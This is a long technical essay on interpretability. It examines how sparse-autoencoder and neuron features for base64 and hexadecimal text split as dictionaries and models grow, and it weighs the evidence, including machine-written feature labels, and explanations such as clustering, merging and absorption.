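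The derivation suggests a simple test of the interpretation of A/1/1544. In encoded ASCII, + and / can appear only as the fourth character of a group, where + comes from the byte for > or ~, and / from the byte for ? or the delete code. In random base64 they are as common as any other character. If the feature represents encoded ASCII, its logit weights for + and / should be lower than those of A/1/2357, relative to other base64 tokens. The paper compares the logit weights of the letter and digit features in detail but doesn't make this comparison for A/1/1544.

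### What is missing for the ASCII feature

There is much less evidence for A/1/1544 than for A/1/2357. The paper has no score for encoded ASCII to correlate with the feature, and no estimate of the feature's specificity or sensitivity. It also doesn't report the feature's closest neuron or a match in transformer B. The only ablation results for the feature are the individual examples in the online browser.

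Bricken's thesis describes the feature as specific to base64 that decodes to ASCII, while the paper says only that it "seems to respond" to such strings. The paper's wording fits the evidence better, given the limits of top examples. The statement in thebasepoint's thread that every example decoded cleanly is stronger, but the thread doesn't give the number of examples or the weakest activation among them.

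The feature might also depend on something narrower than ASCII, such as encoded indentation or a few dozen fragments common in encoded code. Either would produce top examples that decode to text.

Researchers could easily tell these possibilities apart by encoding data of their own choosing. A feature for encoded text in general should fire on an encoded novel as well as on encoded Python. If the feature responds to indentation, removing the leading spaces from the code before encoding it should stop it from firing. Encoding random bytes whose first bit is always 0 would test whether the fixed bits are enough to activate the feature without familiar words or spaces. Researchers could also use these strings to measure the feature's sensitivity, because they would know what each one contained.

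### The directions of the three features

The three features in A/1 have similar decoder directions. They promote largely the same tokens, so one would expect them to correspond to similar neuron activity.

Bricken and colleagues looked at this on a larger scale by plotting the decoder directions from A/0, A/1 and A/2 together with UMAP, which projects high-dimensional points onto a plane and tries to keep near neighbours together. The base64 features formed a cluster, as did the Arabic features, and many other tight clusters corresponded to specific contexts. Features in the larger dictionaries thus lie near the features they resemble in the smaller ones, although the dictionaries were trained separately.

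UMAP distorts distances, so the map shows that the base64 features are neighbours but not how close they are. The paper doesn't give the angles between them.

Similar decoder directions make it harder for the encoder to determine which feature is present. If it detected each feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's decoder direction, a letter token would produce a high reading for the digit feature too.

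As an invented example, suppose the directions for letters and digits are (0.96, 0.28) and (0.96, −0.28), where the first coordinate is what they share and the second is what distinguishes them. If a letter token produces exactly the letter direction, the letter feature's reading is 1 and the digit feature's is 0.84. The encoder can subtract a constant to set the lower reading to zero, but the constant must lie between 0.84 and 1, so a little noise could cause a mistake.

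If the encoder's weights are instead (0.8, 0.6) for letters and (0.8, −0.6) for digits, the readings for the same token become 0.94 and 0.60. The gap between them more than doubles, from 0.16 to 0.34, because the encoder now gives more weight to the coordinate that distinguishes the two features.

Bricken and colleagues report that in the trained autoencoder, the encoder weights of the three base64 features are similar to each other but point further apart than the decoder directions do, which helps to distinguish the features. This was one of their reasons for giving the encoder and decoder separate weights, when many autoencoders use the same weights for both.

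Nanda found a similar difference in his replication on a GELU model. In a comment published with the paper, he reports a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a feature's encoder weights and its decoder direction. He explains that the encoder weights are optimized to detect a feature without interference from similar ones, while the decoder direction is optimized to represent the feature itself.

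### The many features in the largest of the three dictionaries

The paper describes base64 in A/2 in much less detail, without listing the features, giving their exact number, or explaining what distinguishes them. There would be twelve if base64 had kept the share of the dictionary it had in A/1, but that share had already fallen between A/0 and A/1.

The team also traced features for mathematical writing through the same three dictionaries, and these suggest what to expect. To link features from different dictionaries, the team compared two features' activations only on the tokens where one fires, then only on the tokens where the other fires, and kept the higher similarity.

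Comparing two features only on the tokens where the narrower one fires can show that it is part of the broader one. Suppose a broad feature fires on 100 tokens, a narrow one fires on 10 of them, and each fires equally strongly on all its tokens. Their cosine similarity is only 0.32 over the whole text, because the narrow feature misses 90 of the tokens, but it is 1 over the 10 tokens where both fire.

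A/0 has a feature for the word "the" in mathematical prose, which promotes general words like "denominator" and "theorem". A/2 has narrower versions, including one for machine learning that promotes "dataset" and "classifier". But the links between dictionaries don't form a simple tree, because features merge as well as split from one dictionary size to the next.

If base64 follows this pattern, some features in A/2 may combine the two distinctions in A/1, for example by responding only to digits in encoded text. Others may respond to particular fragments, or to base64 in certain places, such as web addresses and email attachments. Nobody appears to have published a test of this. Running the masked comparison on the base64 features would at least show which features in A/2 overlap with A/1/1544 and which overlap with the other two.

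A longer list of base64 features isn't necessarily a more accurate description of the model. Bricken said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a growing dictionary might at some point start fitting noise, or patterns in the data that the model doesn't use. There is good evidence against this for the digit feature, since its logit weights differ from the letter feature's in the way one would expect from the tokenizer. The ASCII feature has no published evidence of that kind, and most of the base64 features in A/2 don't even have a published description.

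He also pointed out that one can always go back to a single base64 feature when the finer distinctions don't matter. A/0/45 may well be more convenient than the three features in A/1 for checking only whether the model is processing base64, because it covers the whole string. The finer features are useful for understanding what the model predicts next.

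## The hexadecimal neuron that splits as models grow

One base64 feature became three when the dictionary grew, while the transformer stayed the same. The year before, Elhage and colleagues had seen something similar when comparing transformers of different sizes. A small SoLU model had a neuron for hexadecimal. In a larger model, this neuron appeared to have split into several, each for a specific hexadecimal character, such as "3". They call this neuron splitting.

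### What the SoLU team reported

Very little is public about the hexadecimal case. The team describes it in one sentence, in a list of patterns they noticed while exploring their models but say they hadn't investigated in detail. They don't give the sizes of the two models, how many neurons replaced the first one, or any text on which the neurons fire. Bricken and colleagues later mentioned a hexadecimal neuron in one-layer SoLU models, so the small model was probably one of those. The larger one was presumably among the models with 16 to 64 layers that supplied most of the team's other examples.

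If the original neuron split, the new neurons should together fire wherever it did, and the larger model should no longer have a neuron for hexadecimal in general. Finding a neuron for "3" in hexadecimal isn't enough to show that this happened, and someone browsing a model with 16 or more layers could easily overlook a general hexadecimal neuron.

SoLU makes this even more likely, because a large input to one neuron shrinks the outputs of the others in its layer. If a general hexadecimal neuron had an input of 4 on some token and the neuron for "3" had an input of 6, the general neuron would output only 0.48, counting just these two neurons.

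The team's other example of neuron splitting involves German. A neuron in a small model responded to tokens that also occur in English when they appeared in German text. In a larger model, it seemed to split into neurons for specific German tokens, such as "die", a German word for "the". The evidence is slightly better here, because the team shows three neurons that fire on "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively, and not in the other two languages or in English. So larger models have neurons for one word in one language, but the team doesn't trace them back to the neuron in the smaller model.

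In both examples, a neuron for a context is replaced by neurons for particular tokens in that context. Hexadecimal characters are ambiguous in much the same way as "die", since each is also an ordinary digit or letter. A 3 in a price might come before a full stop or a percent sign, while a 3 in a hash usually comes before another hexadecimal character.

This ambiguity explains why a model would distinguish hexadecimal from other text, but not why it would need a separate neuron for "3". The tokenizer could explain a neuron for lone digits in general. If every pair of digits merges, a lone digit rules out ten of the sixteen hexadecimal characters as the next one. That reduces the loss by up to ln(16/6), or 0.98 nats, compared with 0.17 in base64, though runs of three or more digits are common in hexadecimal and make the reduction smaller. A single neuron would be enough for this, because all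 ten digits rule out the same characters.

A neuron for "3" makes more sense if later layers use its output. Elhage and colleagues found that early neurons in their larger models often turn raw tokens into something more meaningful, for example by separating the "<" in Python code from the "<" in HTML. The hexadecimal neurons may do something similar, but the team doesn't say which layer those neurons are in.

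### Why hexadecimal has a unit of its own

The one-layer ReLU model also represents hexadecimal separately. Its smallest dictionary has the hexadecimal feature A/0/119, which Bricken and colleagues compare to the SoLU neuron. The next dictionary has A/1/3817, which they say predicts hexadecimal strings.

It may seem odd that a model would need both a base64 unit and a hexadecimal one, since every hexadecimal string is also a possible base64 string. But the two encodings make the same string likely to very different degrees. Take the eight characters 7E41B09C, and assume that each encoding uses all its characters equally often:

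```
under hexadecimal:   (1/16)^8  ≈  2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰
under base64:        (1/64)^8  ≈  3.6 × 10⁻¹⁵
ratio:               4^8       =  65,536
```

Each additional character multiplies the ratio by 4. Even if base64 were 100 times as common as hexadecimal, hexadecimal would be the better guess after four characters, and the odds in its favor would be about 655 to 1 after eight.

A model that recognises hexadecimal can also predict it much better. Its loss is ln 64, or 4.16 nats per character, if it treats the string as base64 and spreads its probability evenly over 64 characters, but falls to ln 16, or 2.77 nats, if it uses only the 16 hexadecimal digits. This reduction of 1.39 nats is far greater than the gain from the digit clue in base64, and more than twice the maximum average gain from knowing that a base64 string encodes ASCII text. Over a 32-character hash, the reduction totals about 44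 nats.

These figures may help explain why hexadecimal already has a feature in A/0, where base64 has only one. Because of the saving, training favors different activations for the two encodings, and the autoencoder can then detect the difference.

The base64 score misclassifies hexadecimal strings as base64 because it doesn't compare the two encodings. On these strings, the model seems to distinguish the encodings more finely than the program researchers wrote to test it. They could correct the score by comparing base64 with whichever alternative fits the string best. The string 7E41B09C would then score at most −ln 65,536, or about −11.1.

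A score for hexadecimal would have the same problem with decimal numbers, because all ten decimal digits are also hexadecimal digits. Eight random decimal digits are about 43 times as likely under a decimal model as under a hexadecimal one, a much weaker contrast than between hexadecimal and base64. Long decimal numbers would therefore be a demanding test of whether A/1/3817 is specific to hexadecimal, as would ordinary words such as "decade" and "facade", which contain only the letters a to f.

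Bricken and colleagues don't report such tests, or a correlation for either hexadecimal feature. They also don't say whether A/1/3817 is the only hexadecimal feature in A/1. It is therefore unclear whether hexadecimal split between the two dictionaries, as base64 did from one feature into three.

### Signs of splitting in ordinary models

The best later evidence on neuron splitting comes from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), though it doesn't involve encoded text. The study covered seven Pythia models, which use GELU and range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It tested for more than 100 properties of text, including programming language, parts of speech and capitalisation.

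They used sparse probes, which are simple classifiers that can read only a limited number of neurons, k. If a probe with k = 1 detects French well, some single neuron tracks French. If only probes with a larger k do well, the information is spread over several neurons. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines specificity P and sensitivity R:

```
F1 = 2PR / (P + R)
```

On average, properties became more concentrated in a few neurons as the models grew, as one might expect, since larger models have more neurons to assign. Programming languages and facts about people followed this pattern, but the representations of parts of speech and compound words changed little. For some of the simplest properties of plain text, the smallest models seemed to have the most concentrated representations.

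Gurnee and colleagues think neuron splitting explains this reversal. In their example, a small model might have one neuron for all text in capitals, while a larger model could have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting on the internet. No single neuron in the larger model would then cover every case. This is a proposed explanation, because they don't follow a particular neuron from one model to the next.

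The effect could be large for hexadecimal. Suppose a small model has one neuron that fires on all hexadecimal tokens and nothing else, so its F1 score is 1. A larger model has sixteen neurons, one for each hexadecimal character, and the hexadecimal text consists of single-character tokens that are all equally common. Each neuron still has a specificity of 1, but its sensitivity is only 1/16, so its F1 score is 0.12. A probe that reads all sixteen neurons scores 1 again. If we judged the larger model by its best single neuron, it would seem to have lost its ability to detect hexadecimal, even though it represents hexadecimal in more detail.

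Superposition could also produce low scores for single neurons and high scores for groups. Gurnee and colleagues suggest checking which neurons fire together. After a clean split, only one of the sixteen neurons would fire on a given token, whereas in superposition several would fire at once, and each would also fire on unrelated text.

In the same study, setting one French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons. In the largest, with about 524,000, the increase was only 0.2%. This is consistent with a general neuron splitting into many narrower ones as models grow. But the larger model might instead have several neurons that do much the same thing, so that removing one has little effect.

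Larger models also learn rarer properties that smaller models ignore. Gurnee and colleagues consider this the other main reason for the changes they saw with size. A neuron for "3" in hexadecimal could be newly learned rather than the result of a split, and the general hexadecimal neuron might still exist in the larger model.

### Two models, or two descriptions of one model

Neuron splitting and feature splitting look alike in a list of units, but only neuron splitting involves a change in the model. The larger model has different weights and makes different predictions. In feature splitting, researchers change only the dictionary and get a finer description of the same activations.

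Feature splitting can therefore reveal distinctions that a model already makes. The one-layer transformer treated lone digits in base64 differently from letters before anyone trained a dictionary large enough to give them separate features. But a larger dictionary can't show what a larger model would learn. Some of the extra features may also reflect patterns that the model doesn't use.

Neurons don't depend on a dictionary in this way. If a larger model has a neuron for "3" in hexadecimal, that neuron is part of the network, however someone finds it. It is much harder to show that the neuron exists because the model is larger. The small and large models also differ in depth and in their random starting weights. Starting weights alone can change which neurons a model has, as the comparison of transformers A and B showed. To attribute a split to size, researchers would need several models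 of each size. If some of the small ones also had neurons for single hexadecimal characters, size would be a poor explanation for the split.

A specialized feature or neuron also may not be traceable to a single general one. Bricken and colleagues found that small dictionaries can represent a token in a particular context with either a general feature for the context or a general feature for the token. A feature for "3" in hexadecimal could therefore come from splitting a hexadecimal feature by character or a feature for the digit 3 by context. The same may be true of neurons. The one in the larger SoLU model might have as much in common with a small model's neuron for the digit 3 as with its hexadecimal neuron.

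The small model might have represented "3" in hexadecimal with a combination of neurons, so neuron splitting doesn't show that it couldn't make the finer distinction. Bricken and colleagues describe superposition as a way for a small network to approximately simulate a much larger one in which fewer units are active at a time. If that is right, some features that a large dictionary finds in a small model should resemble neurons in a larger model.

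Hexadecimal would be a convenient case for testing this. Researchers could train dictionaries of increasing size on the small SoLU model and look for a feature that fires only on "3" in hexadecimal. If they found one that fired on the same tokens as the larger model's neuron, the larger model would have a separate neuron for a distinction the small model already made. If they found none at any dictionary size, the larger model would more likely have learned something new, although the autoencoders might have missed the feature.

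## Encoded-text features in the dictionaries of larger models

Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts dictionaries for larger models from many research groups and gives each feature its own entry. One such feature is number 129438 at layer 11 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta. According to its label, it fires on long runs of base64-style characters, such as the payload of a PEM block. PEM is a text format for cryptographic keys and certificates that puts base64 between a BEGIN line and an END line. The feature fires on 0.013% of tokens, or about one in 7,700.

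The label uses the word "neuron", but this must be a dictionary feature, because a layer of this model has only about 14,000 neurons.

The tokens with the highest logit weights for this feature include "Ign", "htmlentities" and "freezes", which have nothing to do with base64, and all the listed weights are within 0.08 of zero. The entry shows the notice "No Known Activations" in place of the usual passages that activate the feature. This can't be literally true, because the feature's density is above zero. The same notice appears for features that fire more than 20 times as often, so it is probably a technical fault. Without the passages, the label is the only evidence that the feature responds to base64.

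### What a machine-written label establishes

Language models write most of these labels. A model receives passages and the feature's activation on each token, then suggests what the active tokens have in common. A label that mentions base64 therefore means that the labeling model described some of the passages as base64. The label doesn't show how often the feature fires on other text, how much base64 it misses, or how it affects the output.

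The label may also depend on very little text. Feature 103463 at layer 34 of Gemma 2 27B, a Google model, fires on 0.003% of tokens. Neuronpedia lists a sample of 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. If the 0.003% figure comes from this sample, the feature fired about 94 times, and a single passage from a key file could account for every firing.

OpenAI's o4-mini labeled this feature a detector of base64-style data, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labeled it "computational and technical terms". The second label fits the tokens the feature promotes, which include "Sortable" and "Fingerprint", so the first label may describe the text where the feature fires and the second what it predicts.

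Other disagreements are harder to reconcile. Neuronpedia has two labels for feature 1209 at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B's chat version, one about base64 encoding and decoding and the other about 64-bit integer types. The labels have little in common except the number 64, which may be what the feature responds to.

Most of the labels have no accuracy score, and those that do aren't always useful. A label for feature 23356 at layer 8 of GPT-2 small has an average score of 70 on Neuronpedia, but it describes "a specific character that appears repeatedly" without naming the character.

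It would be better to sample activations of every strength and rate each one against the label. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did this in *Scaling Monosemanticity* for four features of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, using Claude 3 Opus to rate about 1,000 activations of each. The strong activations fitted the labels well, and the weak ones less well. A program could do most of the rating for base64.

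### Candidates in GPT-2 small

The public dictionaries for GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, include several features with labels that suggest encoded text. Like most dictionaries in this section, they break down the residual stream (the vector that each block receives and adds to), not the activations inside the MLP.

| Feature | Layer | Dictionary size | Density | Label | Some promoted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
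| 19756 | 2 | 24,576 | 0.012% | hexadecimal codes | xc, xf, xd, xe |
| 617 | 5 | 24,576 | 0.074% | alphanumeric sequences and upper-case letters | ZX, qq, Bs, XM |
| 7326 | 6 | 46,080 | 0.099% | strings representing hexadecimal codes | esta, addy, anger |
| 21921 | 8 | 24,576 | 0.118% | unique strings of characters | AAAAAAAA, jpg, 00200000 |
| 5306 | 8 | 24,576 | 0.133% | numerical values or codes | ness, ly, est |

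The layer 2 feature on Neuronpedia probably responds to bytes written in the form \xe2\x80\x99, which is common in programs, rather than to hexadecimal in general. A feature active in such a sequence would be expected to promote tokens like xe and xc, which begin the next byte, whereas hashes and colour codes don't contain an x. Feature 8639 in layer 1, from the same set of dictionaries, may have a similar role, since one of its Neuronpedia labels is about hexadecimal colour codes and another is about the letter x.

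Feature 617 is the closest of the five to a base64 feature. The fragments it promotes on Neuronpedia closely resemble those promoted by the base64 features in the one-layer model. But the same fragments would also be good predictions in serial numbers, video IDs and shortened web addresses, and base64 appears in neither of the feature's labels.

The evidence that feature 21921 on Neuronpedia represents encoded text is mixed. It promotes "AAAAAAAA", which is the base64 encoding of six zero bytes, and "00200000", which could be hexadecimal. But it also promotes "jpg", "ItemImage" and "upload", which are more likely to occur around image files.

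The other two labels look doubtful. On Neuronpedia, feature 7326 promotes pieces of ordinary words and names. Feature 5306 strongly promotes endings such as "ness", "ly" and "est", which follow adjectives, not numbers. Such a coherent group of tokens is unlikely to arise by chance, so that feature's label is probably wrong.

None of these entries shows that GPT-2 small has a feature specific to base64. This may be partly because the dictionaries were trained using text from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages linked on Reddit, which contains far less code than the Pile.

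### Candidates in Gemma, Llama and newer models

The best-supported case is a hexadecimal feature in Gemma 2 27B, feature 103192 at layer 10. It comes from a dictionary of about 131,000 features and fires on 0.004% of tokens. Neuronpedia has three labels for it, each from a different language model, and all describe hexadecimal. Seven of the ten tokens it promotes most are single digits.

The letters a to f are missing from this list, possibly because Gemma's tokenizer keeps every digit separate but joins letters into longer tokens, which spreads the probability of a letter over many tokens. Digits would also be good predictions in phone numbers and prices, so the logit weights support the labels but are not specific to hexadecimal.

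Gemma's tokenizer never joins digits, so the tokenization pattern that explains the one-layer model's separate base64 feature for digits does not occur in Gemma. If a Gemma dictionary had separate base64 features for digits and letters, they would need a different explanation.

At layer 22 of the same model, feature 104716, from a dictionary of the same size, has two labels on Neuronpedia, and both describe hexadecimal strings. The feature fires on 0.012% of tokens. Yet its most promoted tokens are "the" and "rsquo", neither of which continues a hexadecimal string. The matching labels are weak evidence, since they may agree because the models that wrote them were given the same examples.

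The layer 34 dictionary that contains the possible base64 feature 103463 also has feature 84223, which fires about ten times as often. Neuronpedia labels feature 84223 "base64 encoding", but it promotes "Sixty", "6", "encoder" and "encoded". These are good predictions in text that discusses base64, where "6" follows "base", for example, but they are not typical continuations of an encoded image. The feature seems to respond to the name of the encoding rather than to encoded text, so someone who searched for "base64" and read only the labels could easily choose the wrong feature.

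The candidates in Gemma 2 9B come from smaller dictionaries, with 16,384 features each, and seem to be broader. Feature 1645 at layer 24 fires on 0.191% of tokens and has three labels on Neuronpedia, two about hexadecimal strings and one about image metadata. Feature 9441 at layer 23 fires on 0.307% of tokens and has a vague label about data strings related to encoding or decoding. The promoted tokens don't help identify what either feature represents. Smaller dictionaries are expected to have broader features, but these models and layers differ too much for the comparison to be evidence of feature splitting.

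Neuronpedia also hosts dictionaries for newer models, including Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) succeeds the collection that includes the Gemma dictionaries above. These newer dictionaries may well contain encoded-text features, but there don't seem to be any published case studies.

### Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. They describe many features, including ones for famous people, security flaws and errors in code, but none for base64 or hexadecimal.

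This is weak evidence that the model has no such features, because the team could describe only a tiny fraction of the features they found. They also measured how common a concept must be before a dictionary is likely to have a feature for it. The chance passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of features that ever fired. For the smallest dictionary, where about 2% of features never fired, this is roughly one token in a million. The Llama feature fires more than 100 times as often. If encoded text is similarly common in the data for Claude's dictionaries, even the smallest is likely to have a base64 feature. However, the rule comes from single words, such as the names of animals and chemical elements, so it may not apply to base64.

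The team found it difficult to measure sensitivity because unbiased samples of text about a concept are hard to generate. This is much less of a problem for encoded text, because a program can encode any file.

Features did split as the dictionary grew. A San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. But a group of earthquake features in the two larger dictionaries had no nearby counterpart in the smallest, so not every narrow feature in a large dictionary comes from a split.

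### Tracing a base64 split in GPT-2

Nobody appears to have traced a base64 split in a larger model, although suitable dictionaries exist. In July 2024, Joseph Bloom released a series for studying feature splitting at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, according to Neuronpedia. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues used eight dictionaries at this layer, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, each twice the size of the one before. They mention the base64 split in the one-layer model as an example but don't report one of their own.

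To trace one, researchers could:

1. Encode text, images and random bytes in base64, and record which features in each dictionary fire on the results but rarely on ordinary text.
2. Compare the decoder directions of these features between dictionaries of neighbouring sizes.
3. Check whether the narrower features together fire wherever the broader one does.

For the second step, Leask and colleagues link two features if their directions have a cosine similarity above 0.7. This is a reasonable shortcut, since at similarities above 0.5 the directions predicted how similar the features' activations were with an R² of 0.87. Of the 1,536 features in the larger dictionary, 657 had no counterpart in the dictionary with 768. Adding such features to the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstruction, which suggests that they captured something it had missed.

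The threshold could still mislead. Suppose the small dictionary has perpendicular directions for "base64" and "digit", and the large one has a feature exactly halfway between them. Its cosine similarity with each is 1/√2, or 0.707, so it barely counts as linked to both. If it combined three perpendicular directions equally, its similarity with each would be 1/√3, or 0.577, and it would count as new even though the small dictionary already had all its parts.

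The frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet gives a rough starting point for a search for feature splits. If the rule held here, a feature as common as feature 617, which fires on about one token in 1,350, should first appear in the dictionary with 1,536 features, and one as rare as feature 19756 should first appear in the dictionary with 12,288. In each case, the search would then have several larger dictionaries to cover.

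Layer 8 may not be the best for this, however. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) chose it because a layer near the end should have many features without being specialised for predicting the next token, and Leask and colleagues followed suit. The digit feature in the one-layer model is useful mainly for predicting the next token, so a similar feature might be easier to find in the last few layers.

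### Measuring a feature's effect in a deep model

The logit weights on Neuronpedia describe only a feature's direct effect on the output, but in a deep model a feature can also affect the output through later layers. Llama 3.1 8B has about 20 layers after layer 11, so a feature at layer 11 could make base64 much more likely by activating later features, even if its own logit weights are near zero. The unrelated tokens in the Llama entry are therefore not evidence against its label.

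Templeton and colleagues estimate the full effect with attribution. They choose two possible next tokens and calculate the gradient g of the difference between their logits, which measures how that difference responds to small changes in the residual stream. For a feature with activation f_i and direction d_i,

```
attribution = f_i (g · d_i)
```

For base64, one might compare the logits of the fragment zA and "the". If g · d_i is 0.2 and the activation is 5, the feature contributes about 1 to the difference between the logits, so removing it would divide the odds of zA against "the" by about 2.7. This is an approximation, because g is accurate only for small changes. Ablation measures the effect exactly but requires a separate run of the model for each feature.

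On two prompts, the effect of ablating a feature correlated at about 0.81 with its attribution but only 0.12 with its activation strength. A feature can therefore activate strongly on a key file and have almost no effect on the model's predictions there.

They also steer the model by setting a feature to a chosen value c, which amounts to replacing the residual stream x with

```
x + (c − f_i) d_i
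```

Setting c to zero ablates the feature, and setting it to a high value pins the feature, as was done on the one-layer model. Interesting results usually required values beyond a feature's normal range. With the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum, Claude identified itself as the bridge. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

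Steering a model too hard can make it produce nonsense, which would be especially hard to distinguish from base64 because encoded text already looks like nonsense. An experimenter would need to score the output for base64, and would probably also need a control that pushes the model equally hard in a random direction. There seem to be no published steering or ablation results for an encoded-text feature in a larger model.

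### The kind of string and its content

A deeper model might also represent the text that a string encodes. The one-layer model's ASCII feature seems to represent only the kind of data encoded, and recognising common fragments could be enough for that.

Some features in Claude 3 Sonnet respond to the same subject in very different forms. The Golden Gate Bridge feature fires on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the dictionary's training data contained only text. There is no documented case of such a feature firing on a base64 description of the bridge.

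The table shows the expected test results for two idealised features, one for base64 as a kind of string and one for the bridge.

| Input | Base64 feature fires | Bridge feature fires |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the bridge in English | no | yes |
| The same description in base64 | yes | yes |
| The same description in hexadecimal | no | yes |
| Random bytes in base64 | yes | no |

Even a positive result in the second row could come from memorised encodings of common phrases. Adding one or two spaces before the description would help test this, because it would shift the text within the three-byte groups and change most of the encoded characters but not the meaning. A feature that represents the content should still fire.

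## Competing explanations of why encoded-text features split

When the dictionary grew from 512 to 4,096 features, three base64 features replaced one: A/1/2357 for letters, A/1/2364 for single digits and A/1/1544 for base64 that encodes ASCII text. Researchers have proposed at least four explanations for this kind of split, and each implies something different about the digit and ASCII features.

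| Explanation | Digit feature | ASCII feature |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters: the model has groups of similar features, which a small dictionary blurs together | a feature of the model's own | also a feature of the model's own |
| Merging: the sparsity penalty makes it cheaper to combine features that occur together | "base64" combined with "single digit" | "base64" combined with some other feature common in encoded text |
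| Absorption: a general feature goes silent wherever a narrower one fires | A/1/2357 is silent on single digits | A/1/2357 is silent on encoded text |
| Continuous families: the model's representation varies smoothly, so a dictionary can keep dividing it | an arbitrary slice of a smooth range | one step between strings that look random and strings that look like encoded text |

More than one of these explanations could be true, and the two features could have different causes. The main experiments on splitting use names, artificial data and the first letters of words, not encoded text, so the only direct evidence about base64 is what is already known about the three features.

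### Clusters of similar features

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an ideal set of features, which a dictionary of unlimited size would find. They suggest that many of these "true features" form tight clusters because they have similar effects on the output, as the letter and digit features do. A dictionary with only 512 features can't represent them all separately, so it uses a single, less precise feature for a whole cluster.

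The conjecture also explains why small dictionaries contain features that fire on every instance of a single token, such as a P at the start of a word. These features first looked like a bug, because the model can learn what usually follows P without using the MLP. In larger dictionaries, the team found many P features, each with its own context and predictions. The single P feature had apparently combined them.

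If A/0/45 is a blur in the same sense, its direction should be close to the average of the three directions in A/1, weighted by how often and how strongly each feature fires. If nine out of ten base64 tokens contained letters, for example, that average would be close to the letter direction, and A/0 should reconstruct single digits in base64 noticeably worse than letters. Comparing the reconstruction errors for digits and letters would be an easy first test.

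The published facts fit this explanation well. The three features have similar directions and promote similar tokens, and the digit feature differs from the letter feature in a way that makes sense. However, the features would also be similar if a dictionary had built them from simpler parts and "base64" was one of those parts.

### Merging features to reduce the penalty

The L1 penalty is λ times the sum of the feature activations, so a dictionary can lower it by using one feature where it would otherwise need two. Suppose the model has one direction for base64 and another for single digits, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. On a single digit in a base64 string, both are present at strength 1. A dictionary can represent their sum exactly in either of two ways:

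```
two separate features:   1 + 1  =  2
one merged feature:      √2     ≈  1.41
```

The merged feature points halfway between the two directions. Its activation is √2 because the sum of the two directions has that length and a dictionary direction must have length 1. Merging therefore lowers the sparsity penalty by about 0.59λ every time a digit occurs in base64. The reduction is smaller if the two directions are similar. At a cosine similarity of 0.8, for example, the merged feature's activation is 1.90, so the penalty falls by only about 0.10λ.

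The merged feature also takes up an extra place in the dictionary, since base64 and digits still need their own features for when they occur apart. That place could instead hold a feature the dictionary lacks. A missing feature of strength 1 adds 1 to the squared error whenever it occurs, while representing it adds only λ to the loss, a reduction of 1 − λ. If λ is 0.1, this reduction is 0.9, compared with 0.059 for merging. The merged feature is then the better use of the place only if the combination is at least 15 times as common as the missing feature.

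This could explain why features split as dictionaries grow. While a dictionary is small, it still lacks many common features, and adding one of those helps more than merging a common combination into a single feature. Merging becomes worthwhile once the dictionary is large enough that only rare features are missing.

Leask and colleagues found signs of merging in their GPT-2 dictionaries with a method they call stitching, which moves features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. The features with no counterpart in the smaller dictionary fill gaps in it. For example, the 1,536-feature dictionary has a feature for the phrase "make sure", which the 768-feature dictionary lacks. When this feature is active, squared error rises above its usual level by 0.59 in the smaller dictionary and 0.29 in the larger one.

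Other features have counterparts, and adding them without removing those counterparts makes the reconstruction worse because the dictionary then represents the same information twice. The team therefore swapped these features for their counterparts. By adding the new features and swapping the related ones, they moved step by step from 768 features to 12,288. The additions raised the average number of features active on a token, and the swaps lowered it. Both reduced the reconstruction error on average.

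The swaps are consistent with merging, since the larger dictionary represents similar information with fewer active features. Some of its features also resembled several features in the smaller dictionary, which suggests that the larger dictionary had combined those features. But the new features show that a larger dictionary can also capture information missing from the smaller one. A base64 feature in A/2 could be either a swapped feature or a new one.

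### Dictionaries trained on other dictionaries

If large dictionaries merge features, it should be possible to separate them. Leask and colleagues tried this with a meta-autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns to rebuild another dictionary's feature directions instead of a model's activations. They trained it on the 49,152 directions in one of the GPT-2 dictionaries. The meta-autoencoder had 2,304 features and used about four to rebuild each direction.

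The parts often made sense. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. To test this on more features, the team gave a language model a description of the parts of one feature and asked it to pick that feature out of five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% for random guessing.

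The meta-autoencoder's directions were also similar to those in an ordinary dictionary of about the same size. When the team replaced each direction with its closest match from an ordinary dictionary and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. This is good evidence that features in a large dictionary are often built from features that a small dictionary finds directly.

The meta-autoencoder explained only 55% of the variation in the features' directions, so the features aren't built entirely from these parts. The other 45% could be noise, or it could be meaningful structure that the parts don't capture.

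A meta-autoencoder can't easily distinguish merging from clusters, either. Suppose the model really has separate features for letters and digits in base64, and their directions are similar because they promote similar tokens. The meta-autoencoder would probably still find a shared "base64" part, because it can reconstruct both features efficiently by using one direction for what they have in common. Decomposing A/1/2364 into "base64" and "single digit" would show that such a description is possible, but not that the model uses those parts.

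### A separate feature or a sum of two

Bricken and colleagues considered whether their L1 penalty was producing overly narrow features. They had been surprised to find hundreds of features for common words in particular contexts, such as "the" in physics. One of their larger dictionaries, A/4, has more than a hundred features that respond mainly to "the". Representing "the" and physics with separate features would seem more natural, but they concede that the penalty may push the dictionary away from this.

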